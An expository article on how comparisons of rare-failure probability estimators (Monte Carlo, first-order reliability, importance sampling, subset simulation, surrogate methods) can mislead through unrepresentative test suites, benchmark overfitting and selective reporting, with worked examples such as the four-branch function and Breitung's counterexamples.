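# Benchmark overfitting and unrepresentative test problems in comparisons of rare-failure estimators

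## How rare-failure estimators are compared, and three ways a comparison misleads

A rare-failure estimator is a method for estimating the probability that a system with random inputs will fail, when that probability is very small. Structural engineers use such methods on buildings and other structures, where the random inputs are loads, material strengths and dimensions. More recently, AI researchers have taken up the same problem for neural networks, where a failure is an output that the network almost never gives. In both fields, researchers usually choose between methods by running them on test problems with known answers. Such a comparison can favour the wrong method in three ways, even when every number in it is correct.

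### What the methods estimate, and what plain sampling costs

A limit-state function, g, assigns a number to each set of inputs, and the system fails exactly when that number is zero or negative. For a steel beam, g could be the beam's strength minus the load on it. The failure probability, P_f, is the chance that a random input makes the system fail, or P(g(X) ≤ 0). Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, write P_f as an integral of the inputs' probability density over the failing region, and note that this integral generally has no closed-form solution. P_f must therefore be estimated, and each evaluation of g may require a computationally demanding simulation.

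The obvious way to estimate a failure probability P_f is crude Monte Carlo, which draws N random inputs, runs the system on each, and takes the share that fail. The number of failures has mean N·P_f and variance N·P_f·(1 − P_f). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative error, √((1 − P_f)/(N·P_f)). *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) states it in this form. When P_f is small, the relative error is approximately 1/√(N·P_f).

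So the error depends only on how many failures the analyst can expect to see. Reducing it to 10% takes about a hundred failures. If P_f is 10⁻⁶, that means 10⁸ runs, which matches the rule in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) that a probability of 10⁻ʳ needs 10ʳ⁺² samples. At one minute per run, 10⁸ runs would take 190 years of computing. A million runs would produce one failure on average, but 37% of such attempts would produce none and give an estimate of zero.

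The error formula for crude Monte Carlo does not depend on the shape of g or the number of inputs, so the method is the natural source of a reference probability, the value that a comparison treats as true. Some test problems have a formula for this probability. For the rest, researchers use far more runs to estimate it than they allow the methods under test. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, used 10⁸ runs to estimate one reference probability as 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, accurate to about 2% by the formula above, and then compared methods that used roughly 2,000 to 38,000 runs each. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, sampled until the relative error reached 1% on most of their 20 problems. For the four with the rarest failures, this would have taken too many runs, so they used subset simulation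 (explained below) with unusually large samples. This is reasonable, but the reference then depends on one family of methods and could omit a failing region that subset simulation misses.

A method's evaluation budget is the number of runs it may use on one problem. Kinnear and DiazDelaO count only evaluations of g because they assume that everything else takes almost no computation. That is reasonable when g is an hour-long structural simulation, but it may not be when g is a small neural network that runs in microseconds. A budget of total computation makes more sense in that case.

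### Four families of methods

The first-order reliability method estimates the failure probability geometrically instead of by sampling. The analyst rescales the inputs so that they follow independent standard normal distributions, which puts the most probable inputs at the origin. A search, usually following the gradient of g, then looks for the failing point nearest the origin, known as the design point, at distance β. The method replaces the true boundary between safe and failing inputs with a flat one through the design point. The probability beyond this flat boundary is Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so a distance of 4.75 gives about 10⁻⁶. According to Gerasimov and Vořechovský (2023), in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*, the approximation holds when the boundary is smooth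 and g is almost linear in the rescaled inputs. If there is a second flat boundary at the same distance on the opposite side of the origin, the true probability is twice the estimate.

Importance sampling draws its samples from a different distribution, with density q, under which failures are common. Each failing sample x is given the weight f(x)/q(x), where f is the real input density, and the estimate of P_f is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples, N. For example, suppose a system has one standard normal input and fails when that input exceeds 4.75. If the analyst samples from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, about half the samples fail, each with a weight of at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The ideal q is f restricted to the failing region and divided by P_f. Kinnear and DiazDelaO point out that this choice would give an estimate with no variance, but it requires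 P_f, the quantity being estimated. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well q covers the failures. If the system has two failing regions and q puts almost no probability on one of them, the estimate is usually too low and looks precise.

Subset simulation breaks one rare event into a sequence of fairly common ones. The analyst draws N ordinary samples, sorts them by g, and sets a threshold that the lowest tenth fall below. Each of these starts a Markov chain, a random walk that produces new inputs from the original distribution but stays in the region below the threshold. The chains bring the sample back up to N, and the analyst repeats this with lower thresholds until the threshold reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed at each stage, so six stages at one in ten give 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 samples per stage, that takes about 6,000 runs, against 10⁸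 for crude Monte Carlo, though with a larger error. Kanjilal and Bect give 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for the share. Because each stage keeps only the samples with the lowest g, the method can miss the major failing region when g falls fastest towards a minor one.

Surrogate methods use their limited runs of the system to learn the shape of g. The analyst runs the system on a few well-spread inputs, typically tens of them, and fits an approximation that is fast to compute. The most popular kind is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction at every input and a standard deviation for its error. Sampling the approximation a million times takes almost no computation, so crude Monte Carlo becomes practical again. The hard part is choosing the input for the next real run. *Overview of Structural Reliability Analysis Methods* (Huang, El Hami and Radi, 2016) sets out the steps for AK-MCS, a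 widely used method of this kind. AK-MCS divides the size of each prediction by its standard deviation and runs the system on the sample with the smallest ratio, where the sign of g is most in doubt. It then refits the approximation and repeats until every ratio is at least 2, which caps the chance of a wrong sign at about 2.3% for any one sample.

Huang and colleagues tried AK-MCS on a cubic function of two inputs. It needed about 21 runs on average, and its typical error was under 1%. The failure probability was 0.0057, so crude Monte Carlo would have reached a 10% error in about 17,500 runs. The saving looks much less dramatic against that figure than against the million runs in each of the simulations behind their reference value. A smooth cubic in two inputs is also among the easiest functions for a surrogate to approximate. Gerasimov and Vořechovský warn that most surrogate and approximation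 methods depend on smooth, continuous output, and can break down completely when g jumps, contains noise or returns only pass or fail.

All four families save runs by relying on something about g that crude Monte Carlo does without. Jeon and colleagues say the choice of method should depend on the number of inputs, how strongly g curves, whether there are several failing regions, how small P_f is, and how much computation each run takes. An engineer often knows little of this beforehand. Because the best method depends on these factors, whoever picks the test problems has a good deal of influence over which method wins.

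### Three separate faults

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, divide the design of a comparison into data sets, competing methods and evaluation criteria. They start from the conjecture that researchers may choose a design that suits their method and also adjust the method to suit the design. Boulesteix and Eugster (2012), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, had already distinguished several practices that make a new method look better than it is, including searching for a data set on which it performs best and adjusting it to the data sets used during development. They also asked researchers to choose data sets that represent the domain of interest. Both papers concern data analysis in general, but their distinctions apply directly to comparisons of rare-failure estimators,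 where a test suite (the set of problems on which researchers compare methods) takes the place of the data sets.

A test suite is unrepresentative if its problems differ from the intended applications in ways that change which method does best. A suite need not resemble the application as long as it ranks the methods in the same order. Suppose a neutral team takes published methods unmodified, fixes every setting in advance, runs them on 20 smooth functions of two inputs and reports all the results. A surrogate method will probably win. The comparison is fair, and another 20 functions of the same sort would confirm the result. But it is a poor guide for someone whose simulation has hundreds of inputs and jumps in its output. Moustapha and colleagues stated that they left problems with hundreds of inputs out of their benchmark, so readers know its ranking does not extend to them.

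Benchmark overfitting means design or tuning choices that improve results on the suite but not on new problems of the same kind. It can happen even when the suite is perfectly representative. For example, a developer might draw four problems at random from the real applications, try twenty settings of a method on them, publish all twenty sets of scores and recommend the best setting. The winning score is still too high, because part of it is luck with those four problems. Testing on new problems from the same source would expose this error. It would not have exposed the neutral team's mistake, because new problems from that team's source would also have been smooth functions. Boulesteix and Eugster think overfitting is probably the subtlest of the habits they describe. Developers probably can't avoid it altogether, since they improve methods by trial and error.

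Selective reporting means publishing results only for the problems, settings or measures that favour one's own method. It requires neither tuning nor unusual test problems. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) illustrates this by comparing two standard classifiers, logistic regression and gradient boosting trees, on 66 public data sets. Gradient boosting does better on average, but someone who reports only the five data sets most favourable to logistic regression can claim the opposite without changing either algorithm.

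The choice of measure can have the same effect, as Kanjilal and Bect's results show. With 250 samples per stage, ordinary subset simulation gave an average estimate of 3.46 × 10⁻⁵ over 10,000 repetitions, while one version of their new method gave 4.00 × 10⁻⁵. The reference value was 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, so the old method looks better on average. But its individual estimates were typically wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, compared with about six for the new method. The error of a single estimate is the better guide here because a user runs the method only once. Kanjilal and Bect reported both measures, but an author with a stake in the old method could have reported only the average.

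A real comparison can have more than one of these faults. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, invented a prediction method with no expected gain over its competitors and showed how easily questionable practices could make it look superior. Their example shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Two small calculations show how little effort it takes to make a method look better than it is.

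### Five wins out of twenty

Suppose two methods are equally good, so each has an even chance of winning on any problem, independently of the other problems. One method's developer runs both on 20 problems and wants to show five wins. Of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of wins and losses, only 6,196 contain four wins or fewer. The developer can therefore show at least five wins with probability 1 − 6,196/1,048,576, or about 0.994.

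To a reader who thinks the five problems are the whole test, five wins look like decent evidence, since a method has a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five against an equal one. That evidence disappears once the reader learns of the other fifteen problems.

Selecting data sets to make one method look best is harder when many methods are compared, though not by as much as one might hope. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, compared thirteen forecasting methods and found that 46% of them could each be made to look best by choosing just four data sets. A long list of results can also mislead if the author picked it from a longer one. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a public collection of data sets, includes a demonstration in which a worthless distance measure beats the baseline on all twenty hand-picked data sets.

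### The best of twenty settings

The developer with twenty settings and four problems can overfit even if all twenty settings are equally good. If a setting's score varies from problem to problem with standard deviation σ, its average over four problems has standard deviation σ/√4, or half of σ. If the averages are independent and roughly normal, the largest of the twenty lies on average 1.867 standard deviations above their common mean, according to a University of Washington table of expected order statistics. The chosen setting therefore looks better than average by about 1.87σ/√4 ≈ 0.93σ, although its expected advantage on new problems is zero.

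The 0.93σ figure assumes that scores vary independently across settings, but settings of one method tend to do badly on the same problems. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, stress that repeated tries inflate the best score only to the extent that they vary independently. In a model like theirs, where every pair of settings has correlation ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 0.93σ to about 0.3σ, all of which is still spurious.

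Most rare-failure estimators use random samples, so the same method gives a new answer with a new random seed. A developer could therefore inflate a method's score without changing its settings, by rerunning it twenty times and keeping the best run. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found similar variation on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. The gap is well within the error bars, as expected for identical models, but four other models ranked between the two copies.

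A larger suite reduces overfitting. Using 100 problems instead of four cuts the apparent gain from picking the best of twenty independent settings from 0.93σ to 0.19σ. But a larger suite also makes selective reporting easier, because the author has more problems to choose from. The chance of finding five wins is 0.62 with ten problems and 0.994 with twenty. Extra repetitions on the same problems are a poor substitute for new ones. Moustapha and colleagues ran 39 strategies on 20 problems, mostly 15 times each, for nearly 12,000 analyses in all. The repetitions average out the luck of the random seed, but not the luck of which 20 problems were chosen. If the 39 strategies were equally good and varied independently, the best would be expected to look about 0.48σ better than average. They share many components, so the true figure is probably lower.

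## Two-input test functions and what changes in high dimension

Public collections save researchers the work of inventing their own test problems, and most of the problems in them have few inputs. *Test Functions for Reliability Analysis*, from the Python library UQTestFuns, lists eleven functions. Eight have two inputs, and the other three have five, six and eight. rprepo's *Reliability problems*, an online collection, has 29 problems, of which thirteen have two inputs and four have 20 or more.

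Small problems are useful because a researcher can plot a function of two inputs and see where a method went wrong. Most of these functions are also short formulas that a computer evaluates almost instantly, so a billion runs of crude Monte Carlo are practical and give a very accurate reference probability. However, while six of the problems in rprepo have failure probabilities below 10⁻⁵, none of those six has more than ten inputs. A developer could therefore solve all 29 problems without testing a method on a very rare failure in a system with many inputs.

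### The four-branch function

Katsuki and Frangopol introduced the four-branch function in 1994, and UQTestFuns' *Four-branch Function* describes it as a common test for reliability methods. It has two independent standard normal inputs, and g is the smallest of four expressions:

- 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ + x₂)/√2
- 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ + x₂)/√2
- x₁ − x₂ + p
- x₂ − x₁ + p

The system fails when any of the four functions reaches zero. This gives four failing regions, one in each diagonal direction from the origin. Two have curved edges whose nearest points are at distance 3 from the origin. The other two have straight edges at distance p/√2, which is also 3 for the usual choice, p = 6/√2.

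*Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) reports a failure probability of 4.45 × 10⁻³ from 10⁹ samples. Each curved region contributes about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ and each straight one about 1.35 × 10⁻³. Some researchers use p = 7/√2 instead, which moves the straight edges out to 3.5. Each straight region then contributes only 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, and the total falls to 2.225 × 10⁻³.

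For that second version, UQTestFuns lists an "analytical" reference probability of 2.185961 × 10⁻³. This is 1.75% below Yeh's value, whose sampling error is about 0.07%. The listed number equals Φ(−2.85), so someone apparently rounded the distance β to two decimals and converted it back to a probability. The error matters little when methods are wrong by 10%, but it would distort a comparison between methods accurate to 1%.

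The first-order method does fail on this function. Its published estimate for p = 7/√2 is 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, about a tenth of the true value. This equals Φ(−3.5), the probability beyond one straight edge. The search evidently converged on that edge and missed the opposite straight edge and the two curved regions, which are closer to the origin.

The problem is much easier for surrogate methods such as AK-MCS, partly because it has only two inputs, so a dozen runs give a rough picture of the plane. Yeh's comparison started each two-input analysis with 12 runs and allowed about 120 in total. The shape of g also helps, because each of its four expressions is a plane or a quadratic, which a Gaussian process can learn from a few runs, and g has kinks only where two expressions meet.

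Swapping the two inputs, or reversing both their signs, also leaves g unchanged. An ordinary Gaussian process does not exploit this symmetry. But with p = 6/√2 the four regions are equally far from the origin and have similar probabilities, so none is small enough to overlook easily.

Finally, a failure probability near 10⁻³ suits AK-MCS, which picks its runs from a large pool of random inputs drawn at the start and estimates P_f from the same pool. A pool of a million inputs contains about 4,450 failures of the four-branch function, but would contain only about one if P_f were 10⁻⁶. Yeh's rule for pool size would have required 5 × 10¹⁰ inputs for a truss (a framework of bars) with a failure probability of 4.9 × 10⁻⁸. Yeh instead drew a million inputs around the truss's design point, which works if there is only one important failing region and the analyst has found it. Moustapha and colleagues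 also recommend pairing surrogates with sampling methods more sophisticated than crude Monte Carlo.

The four-branch function is still a good test of whether a method finds every failing region, at least with two inputs. Yeh kept the surrogate, the starting runs and the stopping rule fixed, and changed only the procedure for choosing the next run. One standard gradient-based optimizer, choosing one run at a time, got the probability of at least one region wrong by more than a factor of two in all 40 of its four-branch analyses. AK-MCS made this mistake significantly less often. Across all methods and systems, all 198 analyses with an error this large in a region's probability underestimated P_f. Seventeen of those analyses met the stopping rule, with estimates between 38% and 89% of the reference value, and 13 of the 17 used methods that choose runs from a pool.

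Versions of the four-branch system also appear more than once in the collections. The OpenTURNS benchmark suite includes the system (*Using the Waarts four-branch serial system*). In rprepo, one problem is a four-branch system with different constants and inputs, and another is a single curved branch with the constant 3 changed to 2.5. A method that handles one of these problems will probably handle the others, so together they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated problems.

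### Why results with two inputs may not carry over

In *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, Schuëller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004) reviewed approximate and Monte Carlo methods. They concluded that procedures that perform well with few inputs may become impractical as the number of inputs grows, although some kinds of simulation can remain practical. In *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008) explained the difficulty through the geometry of the normal distribution.

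Suppose a system has n independent standard normal inputs. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of n squared inputs, so its mean is n and its standard deviation is √(2n). The distance is therefore close to √n, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large n is. With two inputs, all but about four samples in a million lie within 5 of the origin. With 100 inputs, nearly all samples lie between 8 and 12 from the origin, and only about one in 10¹⁵ lies within 5. Samples near the origin are this rare, even though the density is highest there, because the region around it has almost no volume.

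This can ruin the first-order method, which relies on the design point. One of the problems in rprepo has 100 standard normal inputs and

g = 0.1(x₂² + x₃² + … + x₁₀₀²) − x₁ − 4.5.

At the origin g is −4.5, so the most probable single point is a failure. The nearest point on the boundary is at x₁ = −4.5, with every other input at zero. Because the origin is on the failing side, the first-order method gives a failure probability of Φ(4.5), or 99.9997%. The true probability is 0.038%, because in a typical sample the 99 squares add up to about 99, which makes g about 5.4. If the sum had only one square, the system would fail more than 99.99% of the time and the first-order estimate would be very accurate.

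The error in the example comes from a slight curvature in each of 99 directions, which adds up. High dimension alone doesn't cause it. If the boundary is flat, the first-order method is exact for any number of inputs, because only the distance in one direction matters. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* accepts that the first-order method may work well in many engineering problems with many inputs, but points out that the method gives no indication of how accurate its answer is. The method also takes more computing time as inputs are added, which Adhikari, in *Asymptotic distribution method for structural reliability analysis in high dimensions*, gives as one of two reasons why it becomes harder to use. With n inputs, estimating the gradient by changing one input at a time takes n + 1 runs per step, which is 3 runs with two inputs and 226 with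 225.

### How importance weights degenerate

Importance sampling can fail in a different way. A natural way to produce more failures is to sample every input from a wider normal distribution, with variance s instead of 1. A sample's weight is the ratio of the real density to the sampling density:

w = s^(n/2) · exp(−(1 − 1/s)r²/2),

where r is the sample's distance from the origin. The average weight is always 1. How far the weights spread around that average depends on their second moment, the average of w². Because the inputs are independent, the second moment is a product of n equal factors. Each factor is the integral of f²/q, where f and q are the real and sampling densities of one input, and it works out to s/√(2s − 1) when s is greater than 0.5. The second moment of the full weight is therefore

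E[w²] = (s/√(2s − 1))ⁿ.

For s = 1.5, each factor is about 1.061. With two inputs the second moment is 1.125, so the weights are nearly equal, but with 100 inputs it is about 360. As a rule of thumb, a thousand weighted samples at that point carry about as much information as three ordinary ones.

With 100 inputs, real samples lie about 10 from the origin and samples from the widened distribution lie about 12.2 from it, so the two groups barely overlap. A typical sample from the widened distribution has a weight of about 0.009. The average weight is 1 because rare samples closer to the origin have much larger weights. An analyst who draws a few thousand samples will probably get too few of these rare ones, and the estimate will be too low.

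The second moment covers all samples, but an estimate of P_f uses only the failing ones. To see the effect on the estimate, suppose a system fails when its first input exceeds 3 and no other input matters, so P_f = Φ(−3) = 0.00135. The table shows how many runs three methods need for a relative error of 10%. The second method widens every input to a variance of 1.5. The third keeps the variance at 1 and centres the distribution on the design point, where the first input is 3 and the rest are zero.

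| Number of inputs | Crude Monte Carlo | Wider distribution | Moved centre |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 74,000 | 16,300 | 340 |
| 8 | 74,000 | 23,300 | 340 |
| 28 | 74,000 | 75,800 | 340 |
| 100 | 74,000 | 5,270,000 | 340 |

The wider distribution needs less than a quarter as many runs as crude Monte Carlo with two inputs, but 71 times as many with 100. The ranking reverses at about 28 inputs, so a test suite that stops at eight would not show it. The 98 extra inputs don't affect whether the system fails. They increase the number of runs needed only because the analyst changed their distribution and has to correct for the change.

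Moving the centre avoids this problem, since the weight then depends on the first input alone. In *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, Au and Beck (2003) found more generally that sampling around design points works with many inputs as long as the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of the samples in every direction, stays close to that of the real inputs. They also suggested that distributions fitted to a preliminary set of random samples generally do not work. For strongly nonlinear systems, however, *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) cites Katafygiotis and Zuev for the view that choosing a suitable sampling distribution is practically impossible.

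A method that learns its sampling distribution from data can accidentally do something similar to widening 100 inputs. Suppose the right variance is 1 in every direction, and the method estimates the covariance matrix from 1,000 samples. With two inputs, the fitted variances in different directions will mostly be within about 10% of 1. With 100 inputs, random-matrix theory predicts that they will range from about 0.47 to 1.73. If the fitted variance is 0.5 or less in any direction, the second moment of the weights is infinite.

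Surrogate methods avoid weights but are affected by the same geometry. Two random samples are about √(2n) apart, or 14 when there are 100 inputs, so even after many runs, most points are far from any point where g is known. To compensate, the surrogate has to find some simple structure in g. Gerasimov and Vořechovský divide the input space into geometric cells, but the number of cells grows so fast with the number of inputs that they limit their method to eight inputs, unless a larger problem can be reduced to that size. The largest problems in the UQTestFuns list also have eight inputs, so none is too large for their method.

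Yeh compared methods on a function from Rackwitz (2001), in which the system fails when the sum of n lognormal inputs is too large. One method combined gradient-based refinement with a swarm search, in which many trial points move around, guided by the best locations found so far. With two inputs, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of any of its five competitors, and it needed significantly fewer runs than at least one of them. With 100 inputs, its median error was 63% to 69%, against about 1.2% for two methods that choose points from a pool. Swarm search without the refinement overestimated the failure probability by a factor of more than 20. A researcher who tested only the two-input version might well have chosen the combined method.

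Accuracy can decline more gradually. *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (2011) tested a surrogate on the same function and found that it became less accurate as inputs were added. But the method uses some real runs to correct the surrogate's errors, and it relied more on this correction as the surrogate got worse. It still needed far fewer runs in total than crude Monte Carlo.

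### The Innsbruck benchmark study

In 2004, the Institute of Engineering Mechanics at the University of Innsbruck proposed a benchmark study of systems with many random inputs. A progress report, *Benchmark Study on Reliability Estimation in Higher Dimensions of Structural Systems* (2005), describes three problems meant to cover a wide range of engineering practice. They include linear and nonlinear structures with uncertain material properties, uncertain loads or both. Schuëller and Pradlwarter published the final overview, *Benchmark study on reliability estimation in higher dimensions of structural systems*, in 2007.

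Participating teams applied methods they had developed themselves. In *Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems*, Au, Ching and Beck (2006) ran three versions of subset simulation. The original uses Markov chains and works on all three problems. The second splits promising simulated histories of a structure into several continuations, and the third combines the two techniques. The team found that all three versions were effective with many inputs and that using knowledge of the particular system could save some computation.

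In *Application of spherical subset simulation method and auxiliary domain method*, Katafygiotis and Cheung (2007) tested two of their own methods on the benchmark problems and reported that both were efficient. Spherical subset simulation divides the failing region into parts, estimates the probability of each part as a product of larger probabilities, and adds up the results. The auxiliary domain method first explores the failing region with Markov chains and approximates it by a union of regions with flat boundaries. It then starts subset simulation from samples in that approximation instead of ordinary random samples.

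The organizers' group also took part. The *Benchmark study* overview cites the group's work on line sampling, which searches for the edge of the failing region along lines parallel to a chosen important direction.

These results support the 2004 claim that some kinds of simulation can handle many inputs, but they are much weaker evidence about which method is best. The teams ran their own methods on problems they could study beforehand, and both participating papers reported success. A method's average score would also depend on which problems it could attempt, because splitting and the auxiliary domain method apply only to structures whose properties are known exactly and whose loads vary randomly over time.

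With only three problems, one of two equally good methods will win all three a quarter of the time, if each has an even chance on every problem. The three problems could also be harder or easier than most structures that engineers analyse, and more sampling on them would not show which.

The collections that researchers use now include little from the study. The largest problem in rprepo, a structural simulation with 225 inputs, is credited to Schuëller's 2007 work. Its reference value is in doubt because the entry gives a failure probability of 6.03 × 10⁻⁵ but a β of 3.43, which would correspond to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. These probabilities differ by a factor of five, so at least one of the entry's two values must be wrong.

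### Many inputs, few important directions

A good argument for small test problems is that a simulation may have hundreds of inputs, yet its failures may depend on only a few of them, or on a few combinations. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) gives an example in which 868 random inputs describe how a material's stiffness varies from place to place. Standard cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly refits its sampling distribution to the samples closest to failure, cannot solve this problem efficiently because it has too many parameters to fit. A full covariance matrix has 377,146 parameters for 868 inputs, compared with three for two inputs. The paper's method searches for the few directions that matter for failure and fits its distribution only in those directions, using 100 to 500 samples per stage.

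In that example, the reference probability came from 100 runs of subset simulation, which the paper calls the standard algorithm for problems with many inputs, although its estimates vary a good deal. That is a sensible choice, but Breitung (2017) argued in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* that subset simulation can fail even with few inputs.

If most applications have only a few important directions, a two-input suite may rank some methods correctly. But a method still has to find those directions, which can take more runs when there are more inputs. Yeh tested a system with four failing regions in versions with 20 and 100 inputs. In both versions, only two inputs affect g and the failure probability is the same. The best pool method needed a median of about 200 runs with 20 inputs and about 700 with 100.

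Recent comparisons include more inputs, though often in functions with a simple structure. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) uses Rackwitz's function with 40 inputs and a failure probability of about 0.002. It allows 500 runs, and most strategies improve sharply after 75 to 150 steps, when they first locate the boundary. But the function is a constant minus the sum of the inputs, so a researcher who knew it was linear could recover it exactly from 41 runs.

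*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses a harder test function, which combines a sum over all inputs with second, fourth and eighth powers. The paper's method learns its sampling distribution with neural networks, and it had the lowest typical error of the three methods at every number of inputs tested. This is better evidence than the lowest error on a linear function would be, because the powers make the failing region strongly nonlinear. But the test function still depends on the inputs only through four weighted sums, however many inputs there are.

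*A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy* (2025) uses a test function in which every input matters. The function is a sum of terms that each involve one input or two neighbouring ones, and the new surrogate method beats both the first-order method and AK-MCS on it. However, high-dimensional model representation (HDMR) approximates a function by adding up pieces that each depend on only a few inputs. The test function has exactly this form, so the result is little evidence of how the method performs on systems in which many inputs interact at once.

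The number of inputs is therefore a poor measure of how hard a problem is. A test suite for high-dimensional methods needs some problems with a few important directions, since many applications have them, and some problems without. The 100-input function with 99 squares is a useful problem of the second kind. Its squared inputs all matter equally, so a method that keeps only a few directions will lose most of what determines failure.

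## Breitung's counterexamples to subset simulation

Subset simulation did well on structures with many inputs, including those in the Innsbruck study. Karl Breitung, a reliability researcher at the Technical University of Munich, then built functions of only two inputs on which the method gives badly wrong answers. He presented them in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, a 2017 preprint published in a journal in 2019. Some of the functions are so simple that a reader can work out the true failure probability by hand and see where the method goes wrong.

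### The unstated assumption

Whether an input fails depends only on the sign of g, but subset simulation also uses the value of g to choose which samples to keep. This works if the samples with the lowest g lie on the way to the most probable failing region. Breitung objected that this assumption is hard to justify in general. In his view, the method extrapolates from common inputs near the origin to failures far away, and relies on g keeping roughly the same shape in between.

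In *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, Breitung states the objection in terms of design points. As the threshold c falls to zero, the point on g = c nearest to the origin can jump from one side of the origin to the other. The chains search only near the samples from the previous stage, so they usually can't follow the jump.

### A failing region that almost disappears

Breitung's simplest example has two independent standard normal inputs, and g is the smaller of two terms:

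- 0.85 − 0.1x₁ when x₁ is at most 3.5, and 4 − x₁ when it is larger
- 2.3 − x₂ when x₂ is at most 2, and 0.5 − 0.1x₂ when it is larger

The system fails when x₁ reaches 4 or x₂ reaches 5. The failure probability is 3.20 × 10⁻⁵, which is Φ(−4) + Φ(−5) minus a negligible overlap. The region beyond x₁ = 4 accounts for 99% of this probability. Near the origin, however, g falls ten times faster along x₂ than along x₁.

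The table shows an ideal run in which each threshold keeps a tenth of the remaining probability. The last column gives the share of the kept probability on the x₁ side, where most failures are.

| Probability kept | Threshold on g | Smallest x₁ kept | Smallest x₂ kept | Share on the x₁ side |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10⁻¹ | 0.685 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 50% |
| 10⁻² | 0.267 | 3.73 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.189 | 3.81 | 3.11 | 7% |
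| 10⁻⁴ | 0.111 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 50% |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ (failure) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 99% |

Subset simulation can go wrong at the second threshold, where a run with 500 samples per stage has on average only about half a sample beyond x₁ = 3.73. If no sample lands there, the chains continue along x₂ alone. They could still return to large x₁, but x₁ remains a standard normal input on the x₂ side and exceeds 3.8 only about 7 times in 100,000. If they don't return, the final estimate is close to Φ(−5), or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 110 times too low.

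### Why repeated runs can agree and still be wrong

In *Branching Subset Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) ran the ordinary method on this function 100 times with 500 samples per stage. In 77 runs, no samples reached the area around x₁ = 4, and the estimates were far too low. The other 23 runs reached it and tended to overestimate. The average of all 100 estimates was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, not far from the reference probability. If the low estimates were near Φ(−5), the other 23 must have averaged about 10⁻⁴, three times the true value. They are too high because a run that happens to get one or two samples in an area where the expected number is half a sample gives that area too much weight.

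An analyst who repeats the analysis three times therefore has a 46% chance (0.77³) of getting three low estimates, which agree only because all three runs lost the same region. Taking the median of more runs makes matters worse, because the median converges to the wrong value. If one run gives 10⁻⁴ and several others give values near 3 × 10⁻⁷, the analyst may well discard the only run that found the main region.

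Kanjilal and Bect found that subset simulation's estimates for this function were very poor individually but roughly correct on average, so Breitung's description of them as systematically biased is not quite right. With 500 samples per stage, the estimates had a standard deviation 2.9 times their mean. An average accurate to 10% would therefore take about 840 runs and 3.8 million evaluations of g, more than the 3.1 million that crude Monte Carlo would need.

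### The same failures with a different g

Another of Breitung's examples keeps the failing region fixed and changes only g. The system fails when x₁ exceeds 5 or x₂ falls below −4. The failure probability is again 3.20 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from the x₂ condition. When g was the smaller of 5 − x₁ and 4 + x₂, subset simulation moved towards x₂ = −4 and estimated the probability roughly correctly.

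Breitung then replaced 4 + x₂ with a logistic curve, 1/(1 + exp(−2(x₂ + 4))) − 0.5, which is also negative exactly when x₂ is below −4. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* reports that the samples now moved towards x₁ = 5 and gave an estimate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

The formula in the preprint can't produce that result. The logistic term never exceeds 0.5, and 5 − x₁ is below 0.5 only when x₁ exceeds 4.5. The logistic term therefore determines g for all but about three samples in a million, and lowering the threshold moves the samples towards x₂ = −4, the correct direction. Perhaps Breitung's calculation used a differently scaled curve. Gerasimov and Vořechovský later reprinted the formula and tested their own method on it. Their method uses only whether each input fails, so the test would not have exposed the mistake.

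A change of units makes Breitung's point more simply, without a logistic curve. Suppose 4 + x₂ is a clearance in centimetres and an engineer converts it to millimetres. The term becomes 10(4 + x₂), and the same inputs fail as before. The threshold that keeps 1% of the probability is now 2.67, which samples reach at x₁ = 2.33 or x₂ = −3.73. These distances match the second row of the table with the inputs' roles exchanged, and the later rows match in the same way. Changing the units of one term is therefore enough to hide the main failing region, even though both terms are linear.

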